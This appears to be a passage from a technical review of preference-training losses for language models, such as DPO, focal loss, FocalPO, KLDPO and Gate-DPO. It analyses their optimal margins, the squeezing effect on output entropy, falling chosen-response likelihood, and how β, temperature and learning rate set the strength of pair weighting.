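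These results concern the entropy of the preference probability, which the first section distinguished from the entropy of the model's outputs. The margin connects the two. A preference probability nearer 0.5 means a margin nearer zero, and if that holds for every pair of possible responses, the whole output distribution is closer to the reference model's.

### FocalPO's entropy lemma

Liu and colleagues use the same idea to interpret FocalPO, which gives hard pairs less weight instead of more. Their lemma is the upper bound from the previous section, which combines preference entropy with the DPO loss. They take it to mean that FocalPO weakens an implicit maximum-entropy regulariser in DPO. They then say that FocalPO produces a smoother preference distribution with slightly higher entropy.

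Those two statements are hard to reconcile, because weakening a maximum-entropy regulariser should lower the entropy. DPO's loss also contains no such regulariser for the preference probability, since its optimum is exactly q. The lemma doesn't settle the matter, because it only shows that the FocalPO loss is below a certain quantity. A low FocalPO loss therefore puts no limit on that quantity or on the entropy inside it. Mukhoti and colleagues' inequality does support a conclusion, because it puts the loss above the corresponding quantity, so a low loss limits that quantity.

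The weight ratio contradicts the claim of smoothness. At q = 0.75, the entropy of the preference probability is 0.56 nats at DPO's optimum, 0.65 under focal loss at γ = 1 and 0.54 under FocalPO at γ = 0.05. FocalPO's optimal preference probability is 0.77, only slightly more confident than the annotators' 0.75. FocalPO also gives wrongly ranked pairs less corrective gradient than DPO does, although Liu and colleagues say it curbs overconfidence in wrong rankings. Their experiments report win rates and benchmark scores rather than preference entropy, so they don't test the claim of smoothness.

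### Why the optimum does not settle practice

The calculation assumes many labels for each pair, but most preference datasets have only one. For a pair with a single label, q is effectively 1 and the right side of the condition is infinite. DPO, focal loss and KLDPO then all have their minimum at an infinite margin. Mukhoti and colleagues note in a footnote that, similarly, focal loss in classification has the same optimum as the ordinary log loss when each example has one certain label.

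The losses still differ in how quickly the margin grows. For a single pair on its own, DPO's weight eventually falls in proportion to e^(−m), so the margin grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Focal loss's weight eventually falls in proportion to e^(−(1 + γ)m), so the margin grows more slowly by a factor of 1 + γ. After enough steps, focal loss would therefore produce a smaller margin than DPO, even though neither loss has a finite optimum.

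If a model cannot tell two prompts apart, opposite labels on them can have the same effect as disagreement over one prompt. How much the model averages labels across similar pairs depends on its size and the amount of data. Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested this with image classifiers, using a formula that recovers the true probability from the output of a model that has reached the focal optimum. The correction worked well on the larger of two datasets. On the smaller one it made the standard models' confidence less accurate, and it became less effective as they enlarged the model or cut the training data.

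The value of γ that gave the most accurate confidence on the smaller dataset rose from 0 for the smallest network to 2 for the largest, and to 3 when the largest had only a tenth of the data. They attribute this to large networks becoming overconfident when trained on little data, which focal loss partly corrects. Mukhoti and colleagues saw a similar benefit on another image dataset, where focal loss at γ = 3 cut one network's average calibration error from 17.5% to 5.1%. So focal loss still affects confidence when each example has a single label, although the infinite-data formula no longer predicts the size of the effect. It is uncertain whether the effect carries over to preference training, because language models are far larger than these classifiers but their preference training is usually much shorter.

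Short training can also leave a model far from the optimum of every loss. Liu and colleagues train for one epoch, with β = 0.01 for one of their two models. At that β, reaching DPO's optimal margin of 1.10 means changing the two responses' relative log-probability by 110 nats, while reaching the optimum of focal loss at γ = 1 takes 62. If training stops after a change of 30 nats, the model reaches neither optimum. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that limited capacity and imperfect optimisation often keep models from the theoretical optimum, and their case for choosing among losses with the same optimum depends on this.

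Even complete training may not give each pair its best margin, because all the responses share the model's parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds a compromise that gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and their probabilities are in the proportions e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, where θ is the model's only parameter and is 0 in the reference model. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ, and the policy's average reward falls below the reference model's, even with unlimited, correctly generated preference data.

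In such a case, losses with the ratio e^m can also have different minimisers. Suppose the data contain ten comparisons of responses 1 and 3 for every comparison of each other pair. The true margin between responses 1 and 3 is 1, but the numerical solution gives 0.40 for DPO and 0.32 for SBA with λ = 1. No value of θ fits all three pairs, so the compromise depends on the whole weight curve.

Finally, the data may not compare enough responses to determine the policy. Gopalan and colleagues mention earlier work that traces failures of DPO to this lack of coverage. Kim and colleagues' uniqueness result requires the probability ratios between all possible responses, while a typical dataset has one pair per prompt. Suppose annotators compare only the two least likely responses in the four-response example, with reference probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, and 75% prefer the first. At β = 1, DPO's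 optimum requires the first to be six times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 0.12 and 0.02 satisfy this, as do 0.006 and 0.001. The loss is the same in both cases, but the second puts 99.3% of the probability on responses that no annotator compared. A smaller optimal margin therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays near the reference model. How much probability leaves the compared responses depends on the updates made during training.

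## How an update moves probability towards the likeliest outputs

Because a model's probabilities sum to one, a DPO update on one pair also changes the probability of every response outside that pair. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) analysed how pushing down the rejected response affects those other responses, and called the result the squeezing effect.

### The squeezing effect

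A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π_j = e^(z_j) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

The log-probability of a token l is z_l minus the logarithm of that sum. Its derivative is 1 − π_l with respect to the token's own logit and −π_j with respect to any other logit. As a vector, the gradient is e_l − π, where e_l has a 1 in position l and zeros elsewhere. Pushing token l down with a step of size s therefore changes the logits by

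Δz = −s × (e_l − π)

The logit of l falls by s × (1 − π_l), and the logit of every other token j rises by s × π_j. The logit of a token with probability 0.60 therefore rises six times as much as that of a token with probability 0.10.

The softmax renormalises, so a token can lose probability even when its logit rises. The update multiplies each probability by e^(Δz_j) and divides it by the average of these factors, weighted by the old probabilities. A token gains probability only if its factor is above that average. The likeliest token other than l has the largest factor, so it always gains. Less likely tokens can have factors below the average, in which case they lose probability.

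The four probabilities from the first section, now read as next-token probabilities, show the effect. The starting entropy is 1.03 nats.

| Token pushed down | Step | Resulting probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.71, 0.21, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.79, 0.16, 0.05, 0.003 | 0.65 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.73, 0.21, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.80, 0.09, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.72 |
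| 0.60 | 1 | 0.45, 0.36, 0.12, 0.06 | 1.15 |

When the 0.05 token is the target, it loses only 0.04 of probability, yet the top token gains 0.11. The rest comes from the two tokens in between. The top token gains even when the target has almost no probability to lose. For example, adding a fifth token with a probability of one in 100,000 and pushing it down with a step of 1 still raises the top token to about 0.69 and lowers the entropy to 0.88.

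Repeating the push strengthens its effect. Two successive steps of 1 on the token with an initial probability of 0.05 bring the entropy to 0.60, compared with 0.65 for a single step of 2, because the second step starts from a more peaked distribution.

Ren and Sutherland describe squeezing as worse when the target is less likely. The tokens in between do shrink by larger factors then, but in this example pushing down the 0.25 token changes entropy more than pushing down the 0.05 token does. Whether entropy rises or falls here depends on whether the target is the top token.

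In a simulation with 50 classes, Ren and Sutherland lowered the probability of a class that was already at about 10^(−5). The probability of the most likely class rose sharply and all the others fell, including three that had been fairly likely. When they started from a nearly flat distribution instead, the lost probability spread evenly over the remaining classes. Language models are usually closer to the first, peaked case, since only a few tokens make sense at most positions.

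### Why shared text cancels the effect

The derivation so far covers only the rejected half of the update. The chosen half pulls its own token c up, which changes the logits by +s × (e_c − π). As long as both responses have the same preceding text, the model computes the same π for both, and the two changes add up to

s × (e_c − e_l)

The π terms cancel, so if the next token is also the same in both responses, the total is zero. At the position where the responses first differ, the chosen token's logit rises by s, the rejected token's falls by s, and all other logits stay the same. If the chosen token has probability 0.10 and the rejected token 0.05, a step of s = 1 lowers the top token's probability from 0.60 to 0.53 and raises the entropy to 1.08.

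After that position, the model computes a different distribution for each response because the preceding texts differ. The +sπ term from the rejected response and the −sπ term from the chosen response now act on different contexts, so they no longer cancel exactly. They cancel more when the model's internal representations of the two contexts are more similar. If the responses differ by a single word, the later contexts stay similar and the terms mostly cancel. Two answers written independently usually diverge within a few words, so the +sπ term affects nearly the whole rejected response.

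Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and leave the question of how the two pushes interact to future work. Their proof also holds the model's internal features fixed and updates only the last layer. In a full language model, the derivation gives a tendency rather than a guarantee.

### What the pair's weight changes

In this simplified setting, the step is a product:

s = learning rate × β × w(m) × squared length of the feature vector

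The weight w(m) therefore affects the size of the effect but not its direction. Suppose the other factors multiply to 1 and the target is the 0.05 token. Under DPO, a pair at m = −2 has a weight of 0.88, and one update lowers the entropy from 1.03 to 0.84. A pair at m = 2 has a weight of 0.12 and lowers the entropy only to 1.00. If the target is instead the 0.60 token, an update with the 0.88 weight raises the entropy from 1.03 to 1.14.

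This is the best case for the sharpening claim, and it depends on the rejected response containing many tokens other than the model's most likely one. Off-policy pairs, whose responses come from people or other models, often meet this condition. If the model wrote the response itself and the target token is a random draw from π, the average of e_l is π, so the expected change in every logit is zero. In the example, 60% of draws are the top token and flatten the distribution, while the other 40% sharpen it, and for small steps the two effects cancel on average. A real rejected response is not a random draw, because a judge has picked it as the worse of two, but most of its tokens are still ones to which the model gives high probability.

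Sharpening also builds up over many steps, and the pair has to keep its weight throughout. A pair's own updates always raise its margin, as the next subsection shows, so it can stay hard only if those gains are small or other pairs keep undoing them. Mislabelled pairs could stay hard in this way, but their rejected response is the better one, and the model may already assign it a high probability. In that case, the extra weight would flatten the distribution.

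A focal loss could instead reduce the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The loss on such a pair is small, but the factor 1 − p often fails to shrink the rejected response's gradient enough. If these pairs cause most of the squeezing, a focal loss should reduce it, because it gives them very little weight.

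The margin alone is not enough to tell which account applies to a dataset. Margins often grow because the rejected response has become less likely, so easy pairs tend to have very unlikely rejected responses as training goes on. But in the invented pairs from the first section, the easy pair has the likelier rejected response. If every response has 20 tokens, the rejected response has a geometric mean probability of 0.19 per token in pair A, the easy one, and 0.11 in pair B, the hard one.

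The total weight in a batch also affects how far an update pushes rejected responses down. In the late-training batch with nine pairs at m = 2 and one at m = −2, the weights add up to 1.95 under DPO and 1.12 under focal loss with γ = 2, so with plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, focal loss would push rejected responses down less overall. Adam, the most common kind of optimiser, largely removes differences in overall gradient size, so the hard pair's larger share of the weight under focal loss probably matters more in practice. In that case, hard-pair weighting sharpens the outputs only if the rejected responses in hard pairs squeeze more, per unit of weight, than those in the easy pairs that lose influence.

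### Why chosen responses become less likely

DPO training often makes the chosen response less likely, although half of each update pushes it up. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, give a first-order explanation. Let a be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters, and b the same for the rejected response. One small update on the pair changes them by approximately

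chosen: k × ( ‖a‖² − a·b )

rejected: k × ( a·b − ‖b‖² )

where k is the learning rate times β times w(m). The chosen response loses probability whenever a·b is greater than ‖a‖². With ‖a‖² = 1, ‖b‖² = 4 and a·b = 1.5, for instance, the chosen response changes by −0.5k and the rejected one by −2.5k. DPO counts this as progress, because the gap between them has grown by 2k.

In general, the gap grows by k × ‖a − b‖², which is never negative. This increase is small when the two gradients are similar, so the gap between similar responses grows slowly and their pair keeps its weight for longer.

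A fall is more probable when the rejected response is unlikely, because unlikely responses tend to have large gradients. At a single position, the squared length of e_l − π is 1.34 when the target is the token with probability 0.05 and 0.24 when it is the token with probability 0.60. The pair's weight is part of k, so it can speed up or slow down the fall but cannot turn it into a rise.

To tell whether a fall in the chosen response's probability reflects sharpening, one therefore has to find out where the probability went, and researchers have found different destinations. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall likelihood displacement and links it to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model. In one of its experiments, training a model to refuse unsafe prompts moved probability from the preferred responses to ones with the opposite meaning. Removing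 the pairs that scored highest on this similarity prevented the failure.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue that the probability spreads over responses outside the dataset. Their toy model had four prompts and ten possible responses: four chosen, four rejected, and two that never appeared in the data. The chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, while the two unseen responses gained probability.

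The starting probabilities determine whether squeezing could explain gains by the two unseen responses. To imitate on-policy data, Yan and colleagues set the eight responses in the dataset to 0.12 each, which leaves about 0.02 for each unseen one. Gains from that starting point cannot be squeezing, if squeezing means that probability moves to the responses that were already likeliest. To imitate off-policy data, they used 0.02 instead. If all eight start there, the unseen responses hold about 0.42 each, so dispersal and squeezing would both move probability to them. The problems were mildest when both chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12, and the best response then reached a probability of about 0.6.

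Yan and colleagues' explanation of the fall is less convincing than the experiment. They show that the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This growth comes from the choice of variable and does not carry over to the parameter updates, because a model's parameters act on the probability through its logarithm. Multiplying the derivative by the probability gives the derivative with respect to the log-probability, which is β × (1 − p) and shrinks as the margin grows.

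### Evidence from training runs

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real models by tracking the log-probabilities of many types of response during training. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH (a collection of dialogues). They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. For 500 of the training prompts, they also tracked responses that the models never trained on, such as rephrasings of both answers, answers to other questions and strings of random words.

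During supervised fine-tuning, the chosen response kept gaining probability. During off-policy DPO, every tracked type of response eventually lost probability, including the chosen one. Rejected responses fell faster than chosen ones, and rephrasings of rejected responses fell faster than rephrasings of chosen ones, so the models were still learning the preference.

To find the missing probability, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The sum over positions rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For a response of 100 tokens, the typical probability of the top token would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53. This is direct evidence that next-token distributions became more peaked, but only in contexts taken from the chosen response. It is only weak evidence of how much the model's complete answers vary.

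Two further results fit the mechanism. Models with more supervised fine-tuning before DPO lost probability faster once DPO began, which Ren and Sutherland attribute to the models' more peaked starting distributions. Ren and Sutherland also included the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning to make them more likely before DPO. The top-token sum then dropped at the start of DPO on Anthropic-HH and stayed lower than in the standard procedure.

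Mouiche and Bahi repeated the main measurement on Pythia-410M with 5,001 pairs from Anthropic-HH, training for five epochs at β = 0.1. Relative to the model before DPO, the average log-probabilities changed as follows:

| | Change (nats) |
|---|---|
| Chosen responses | −11.90 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 |
| Likeliest tokens | +5.85 |
| Unrelated responses | −27.55 |

The unrelated responses, including answers to other questions and scrambled text, lost slightly more log-probability than the rejected ones, even though they appeared in no preference pair. A preference margin would show only the 14.45-nat gap that opened between chosen and rejected responses.

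The size of the fall is uncertain. In a separate series of runs with the same model and training budget, Mouiche and Bahi also report a fall, but the DPO baseline for the chosen responses is −4.84 instead of −11.90.

The change in the chosen responses' log-probability also varies between models. On Anthropic-HH, it fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. But LLaMA-7B had barely learned the preferences in Anthropic-HH. The log-probability of its rejected responses fell by only 0.88, so its average margin at β = 0.1 was still about 0.08 after training. With so little downward push on the rejected responses, there was little to cause side effects, so these results don't show that LLaMA-7B resists squeezing.

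Both teams' experiments support the first step in the sharpening claim, that pushing down unlikely responses makes predictions more peaked. Neither team changed how strongly the loss favours hard pairs, so the experiments don't show whether hard pairs contribute more to this effect than easy ones. Ren and Sutherland's derivation applies to any negative gradient that passes through a softmax, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning.

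### Gating the rejected response

Since the pair's weight multiplies both halves of the update, it cannot change their balance. Gate-DPO, the method that Mouiche and Bahi propose, weakens only the push on the rejected response, and only where that response is already unlikely. Writing r for log(π/π₀), the log-probability change since training began, its loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ r(chosen) − g × r(rejected) ] )

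g = σ( α × (q − τ) )

Here q is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, the threshold τ is 0.10 and the steepness α is 50. This τ is unrelated to KLDPO's temperature. The training step treats g as a constant. For the 20-token versions of pairs A and B, g is 0.99 and 0.63, so pair A gets almost the full push and pair B a reduced one. A variant uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead of their geometric mean, with a threshold of 0.005. At that setting, g cannot fall below 0.44.

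The bracket in the loss can be rearranged:

r(chosen) − g × r(rejected) = g × [ r(chosen) − r(rejected) ] + (1 − g) × r(chosen)

So the gated update is a mixture of DPO, with share g, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, with share 1 − g. Text that appears in both responses therefore no longer cancels, and the model learns to imitate it in proportion to 1 − g.

On Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH, gating changed the shift in chosen responses from −11.90 to +1.17 and the shift in unrelated responses from −27.55 to −1.42. The chosen responses also gained in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

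Gating also changes the pair's weight, because the loss depends on the gated margin. If the rejected response has become less likely than under the reference model, the gated margin is smaller than DPO's and the weight is larger. During training on Pythia-410M, the average weight fell by 43.5% under DPO and by about 25% under gating. The gated model kept more weight on its pairs and still squeezed less, which suggests that the push on unlikely rejected responses causes the squeezing, not the weight itself. For a hard pair like B, whose rejected response has become more likely than under the reference model, gating lowers the weight slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73.

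Gating adds less than 5% computing overhead. Its larger drawback is weaker preference learning, as the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by 8.48 nats instead of 14.45. Mouiche and Bahi regard the smaller gap as healthier, but they have run only a pilot test of the answers themselves. Judge models picked the gated model's answers 52% to 69% of the time, on 30 prompts per comparison, and both methods frequently produced repetition loops at this small scale.

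The threshold τ must also be chosen carefully. With τ set to 0.03 and extra supervised training added, the gate barely activated on Pythia-410M, and the log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 5.42 nats.

### Softening the push with MaPPO

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, also shrink the rejected term, but the factor comes from the quality of the responses. A reward model scores both responses on a scale of length 1, and the difference Δ between the scores takes the place of g:

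loss = −log σ( β × [ r(chosen) − Δ × r(rejected) ] )

When Δ = 1, this loss is the same as DPO. When Δ = 0, it only raises the probability of the chosen response, so training on pairs of nearly equal quality, where Δ is near 0, is close to supervised training. Lan and colleagues argue that DPO does the most harm on these pairs because it pushes the probabilities of two good responses apart.

The paper illustrates this with a simple arithmetic question that has two correct answers, which score 0.95 and 0.91. The table gives their log-probabilities before and after training.

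| Model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −14.3 | −43.4 | 29.1 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | 321.7 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 310.7 |

MaPPO kept the chosen answer likely while opening almost the same gap between it and the rejected answer. The rejected answer's log-probability still fell by 278 nats, even though Δ is only 0.04 for this pair. Updates on other pairs probably caused most of that drop, which suggests that a small Δ on one pair doesn't stop its rejected answer from becoming less likely.

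Lan and colleagues derive the factor from a prior distribution over rewards. Their expression for the prior stays below 1 only when the rejected response's implicit reward is negative. In pair B that reward is positive, so the expression exceeds 1 and cannot be a probability. The loss can still be computed for such pairs, but the Bayesian justification does not apply to them.

The method adds no new setting to tune, but it needs a reward score for every response, and any error in those scores changes the balance of the update. Δ also doesn't depend on how likely the rejected response is, so an off-policy pair with a large quality gap gets nearly DPO's full push, however improbable its rejected response has become. In the paper's main comparison, replacing DPO with MaPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to 30.6%.

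### Adding a supervised loss

The most direct way to stop chosen responses from falling in probability is to add a multiple of −log π(chosen) to the DPO loss. Omni-DPO's last term is a selective version of this. At each token, the supervised loss changes the logits by a step times e_c − π. This raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the likeliest alternative's logit falls the most, which reverses the squeezing effect. If the chosen token is the one with probability 0.10, a step of 1 raises it to 0.30. The four probabilities become 0.40, 0.24, 0.30 and 0.06, and the entropy rises to 1.23 nats.

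The supervised term, added as a remedy, can itself narrow the outputs. If the chosen token is already the most likely, the same step raises its probability from 0.60 to 0.73 and lowers the entropy to 0.84. The term also keeps raising the chosen response's probability after the model has learned the preference, because its strength does not depend on the margin. It trains the model to imitate even chosen responses that the annotators only narrowly preferred. Yan and colleagues, who propose an added supervised loss among other regularisers, describe a trade-off between limiting DPO's side effects and keeping the training focused on preferences.

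Ren and Sutherland instead do the extra supervised training before DPO, on both chosen and rejected responses. This leaves the DPO loss unchanged, but it first trains the model to write worse answers. Before DPO, their Qwen1.5-1.8B model won 47% of comparisons against one trained on chosen responses alone. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

Mouiche and Bahi could not reproduce the benefit for chosen responses. In their runs on Pythia-410M, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 12.20 nats with the extra training and 11.90 without it, though that of unrelated responses fell by 20.27 nats instead of 27.55. Making the rejected response more likely at the start only delays the problem if DPO then lowers its probability again over several epochs.

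## How the strength of the weighting is set

Every loss that reweights pairs has at least one setting that controls the strength of the weighting. The same value can have a large effect in one training run and almost none in another, because the weights depend on the margins in the batch. Those margins depend on β, the learning rate and the length of training.

### What each setting does

To compare the settings, suppose a batch has 80 easy pairs with a margin of 2 and 20 hard pairs with a margin of −2. Under DPO, the easy pairs have a total weight of 80 × 0.119 = 9.5 and the hard pairs have 20 × 0.881 = 17.6, so the hard pairs get 65% of the weight although they are only a fifth of the batch.

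Uneven weights also make the batch's average gradient noisier. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

For a batch of 100 preference pairs, the effective sample size is 100 if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single pair has all the weight. If the pairs' gradients are independent and equally variable, their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over that number of pairs.

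The table also shows how much weight goes to wrong labels if half the hard pairs are mislabelled and all the easy pairs are correct. For KLDPO, the table gives the average weight after normalisation.

| Loss | Hard pairs' share | Mislabelled pairs' share | Effective sample size | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 32% | 44 | 0.27 |
| Focal, γ = 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 31 | 0.24 |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 90% | 45% | 25 | 0.22 |
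| Focal, γ = 2 | 98% | 49% | 21 | 0.22 |
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 93% | 47% | 23 | 0.61 |
| KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 100% | 50% | 20 | 0.88 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | 60% | 30% | 50 | 0.24 |
| FocalPO, γ = 0.2 | 42% | 21% | 76 | 0.16 |
| DPO with fixed margin, δ = 1 | 47% | 23% | 69 | 0.41 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 65% | 32% | 44 | 0.42 |
| SBA, λ = 1 | 65% | 32% | 44 | 4.22 |

Raising the focal exponent γ from 0 (plain DPO) to 1 adds 25 percentage points to the hard pairs' share of the weight, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 8. A sweep over γ = 1, 2 and 3 would therefore compare three settings that all give the easy pairs almost no weight. Mislabelled pairs make up only a tenth of this batch, but they get about a third of the weight under DPO and nearly half under focal loss at γ = 2.

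KLDPO's temperature τ works the other way round, with lower values giving a stronger emphasis. KLDPO can also give hard pairs very different weights if their margins differ, which doesn't show in this batch because all 20 have the same margin. If one of them moves to m = −3, focal loss at γ = 2 gives it only 5% more weight than each of the others. KLDPO at τ = 0.1 gives it about 11,000 times as much, which is 99.8% of the batch's total weight, and the effective sample size falls to about 1.

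This sensitivity also appears in the theory. Xu and colleagues bound KLDPO's estimation error for a simplified class of policies, and the bound contains the exponential of the largest possible loss divided by the lowest temperature the analysis allows. The amount of data needed to keep the bound constant is proportional to this exponential. If the largest loss is 2, the exponential is 7.4 at a temperature of 1 and nearly 500 million at 0.1. This is a reason to be careful with low temperatures on small datasets, although the actual error may be far below the bound.

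SBA's λ has no effect on the hard pairs' share in this batch, because the weights at −2 and 2 have the same ratio for every λ. However, λ does change how much weight goes to pairs further from zero. A pair at m = −4 gets 1.1 times the weight of a pair at m = −2 under DPO, 2.7 times at λ = −0.5 and 54 times at λ = 1. At λ = 1, a pair at m = 4 also gets about seven times the weight of a pair at m = 2, compared with less than a sixth under DPO.

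A fixed margin δ makes the weights more even. As δ grows, every weight approaches 1, the hard pairs' share falls toward 20%, and the effective sample size rises toward 100. That limit is the unweighted loss, which Rafailov and colleagues found could make the model degenerate, so a very large δ risks the same result.

Besides its focal exponent, Omni-DPO has a second setting, the constant η, which multiplies the rating gap inside its quality weight. As η grows, the effect of the rating gap on the relative weights of pairs first rises and then falls. For two pairs with rating gaps of 5 and 0.5, the ratio of their quality weights is 1.2 at η = 0.1, 1.6 at η = 1 and 1.0 at η = 10, where both weights are close to 1. Peng and colleagues use the same η for all their models and datasets. If two datasets have different rating scales, the same η produces a different strength of weighting in each.

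### β as a weighting setting

Researchers usually describe β as the setting that keeps the policy near the reference model, but it also determines how unequal the weights are. Suppose the log-probability ratio between the chosen and rejected responses has risen by 50 nats for one pair and fallen by 50 nats for another. At β = 0.01, their margins are 0.5 and −0.5, and DPO gives them weights of 0.38 and 0.62. At β = 0.1, the margins are 5 and −5, and the weights are 0.007 and 0.993. Raising β increases the ratio of the weights from 1.6 to 148 without changing the form of the loss or the policy.

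β can also cancel most of the effect of a focal factor. At β = 0.1, the pairs in the batch of 100 have log-ratio changes of 20 nats in one direction or the other. At β = 0.01, the same changes give margins of only ±0.2. The hard pairs' share is then 23% under DPO, 26% under focal loss at γ = 1 and 30% at γ = 2. At β = 0.1, γ = 2 gave them 98%.

With a smaller β, the log-ratio changes may eventually grow until the margins are as large as before, if training lasts long enough. With only one epoch and a low learning rate, the margins can stay small throughout, and γ then has little effect.

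Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with FocalPO for one epoch, using β = 0.01 and γ = 0.05. At these settings, a pair whose log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses has fallen by 50 nats gets 1.57 times the weight of a pair whose log-ratio has risen by 50 nats, compared with 1.65 times under DPO. Unless the changes reached hundreds of nats, FocalPO gave almost the same relative weights as DPO.

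For KLDPO, β and the temperature τ act almost as one setting early in training. Near a margin of zero, the DPO loss falls by about half a unit for each unit of margin, so a pair's share of the weight is proportional to e^(−m/(2τ)). Since the margin m is β times the log-ratio change, the trade-off depends only on β/τ. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose log-ratio change is one nat lower than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight if β = 0.1, but 2.7 times as much if β = 0.01. A temperature copied from one paper will therefore weight pairs differently in a run with a different β.

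### How the strength changes during training

DPO's margins all start at zero, so the weighting becomes stronger as they spread out during training, even if γ or τ is constant. A longer run or a higher learning rate usually spreads the margins further and makes the weighting even stronger.

In KLDPO's theory, the user chooses how far the worst-case reweighting may diverge from the original data, and this radius determines the temperature τ. In the practical algorithm, Xu and colleagues fix τ instead, so the radius changes during training. At τ = 1, the radius is zero at the first step and 0.47 nats in the batch of 100. Keeping the radius fixed would require solving for τ repeatedly. It would also make the weights very uneven near the start, when differences between the losses are tiny and mostly due to chance.

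Batch size also affects how concentrated the weighting can become in KLDPO if an implementation normalises the shares within each batch. In batches of eight, one extreme pair can take most of the weight in its own batch but none from other batches. In a larger batch, it can take weight from more pairs, so the weighting can become more concentrated.

Some methods deliberately change the strength of the weighting. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier variant, β-DPO, that adjusts β during training according to the reward margins. Because β scales every margin, adjusting it changes both the strength of the weighting and the pull towards the reference model.

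### Why the learning rate has to be tuned as well

Changing the weight curve changes the size of the average gradient as well as how much each pair contributes to it. In the batch of 100, the average weight is 0.27 under DPO, 0.22 under focal loss at γ = 1 and 0.88 under KLDPO at τ = 0.1. If the pairs' gradients point in similar directions, plain gradient descent at the same learning rate takes steps about a fifth smaller with this focal loss than with DPO, and about three times as large with KLDPO. Someone who changes only γ or τ then can't tell whether different results come from the emphasis on hard pairs or from the step size.

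No constant correction to the learning rate removes the problem entirely. Matching DPO's average weight with focal loss at γ = 2 requires a learning rate 1.68 times as high at the first step, when all margins are zero, but only 1.24 times as high in the batch of 100.

Kim and colleagues encountered this problem with Basu's power divergence (BA), the unscaled version of SBA. BA's weight at a margin of zero is 2(λ + 1), so changing λ also changes the step size. At λ = 1 the weight is 4, eight times DPO's 0.5. SBA divides the BA loss by s(λ + 1), which makes the weight at zero margin 2/s. Setting s = 4 makes it 0.5 for every λ, the same as DPO's.

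BA and SBA at the same λ divide the gradient among pairs in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of scale. In their dialogue experiment, Kim and colleagues found that BA failed with invalid numbers at λ = 1.2 and above, while SBA still trained at λ = 3. They attribute the failures to very large gradients. But they used RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so multiplying all the gradients by a constant should have little effect on the updates. The failures may come from something the optimiser does not rescale, such as limits on numerical precision.

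The value s = 4 is specific to losses whose margins start at zero. SimPO's margins do not, so Kim and colleagues readjusted s for it. If the two responses are equally likely per token at the start and the target is 1, matching the starting weight at λ = −0.5 requires s = 4.5.

The match also holds only at the start. In the batch of 100, SBA's average weight is 1.5 times DPO's at λ = −0.5 and about 15 times at λ = 1. However, Kim and colleagues report that SBA's gradient norms stayed close to DPO's throughout training. Most margins in their runs were probably closer to zero than those in this batch, and the team also clipped extreme values.

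Optimisers such as RMSprop and Adam make scale matter less, but they don't remove the extra noise. Focal loss at γ = 2 has an effective sample size of 21, compared with 44 for DPO. Raising it to 44 would require a batch of about 214 pairs with the same mix of margins. Without a larger batch, the best learning rate may be lower even if the average weight has been matched.

This weakens Liu and colleagues' comparison of focal loss at γ = 1 with FocalPO at γ = 0.05. They used the same learning rate for both and call the comparison fair. The average weights are similar (0.22 and 0.24), so step size is unlikely to explain much of the difference. But focal loss has half of FocalPO's effective sample size in this batch, so a learning rate that suits FocalPO could be too high for focal loss. Testing each loss at several learning rates would show whether it is.

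### The values that papers chose

Liu and colleagues fixed FocalPO's γ at 0.05 for both of their models and did not search over it, citing limited computing resources and the risk of overfitting the setting to the benchmarks. They expect a thorough search would improve the results. They did search over the learning rate for Llama-3-8B, where they tried four values from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ and chose 6 × 10⁻⁷. For Mistral-7B, they took a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ from an existing recipe.

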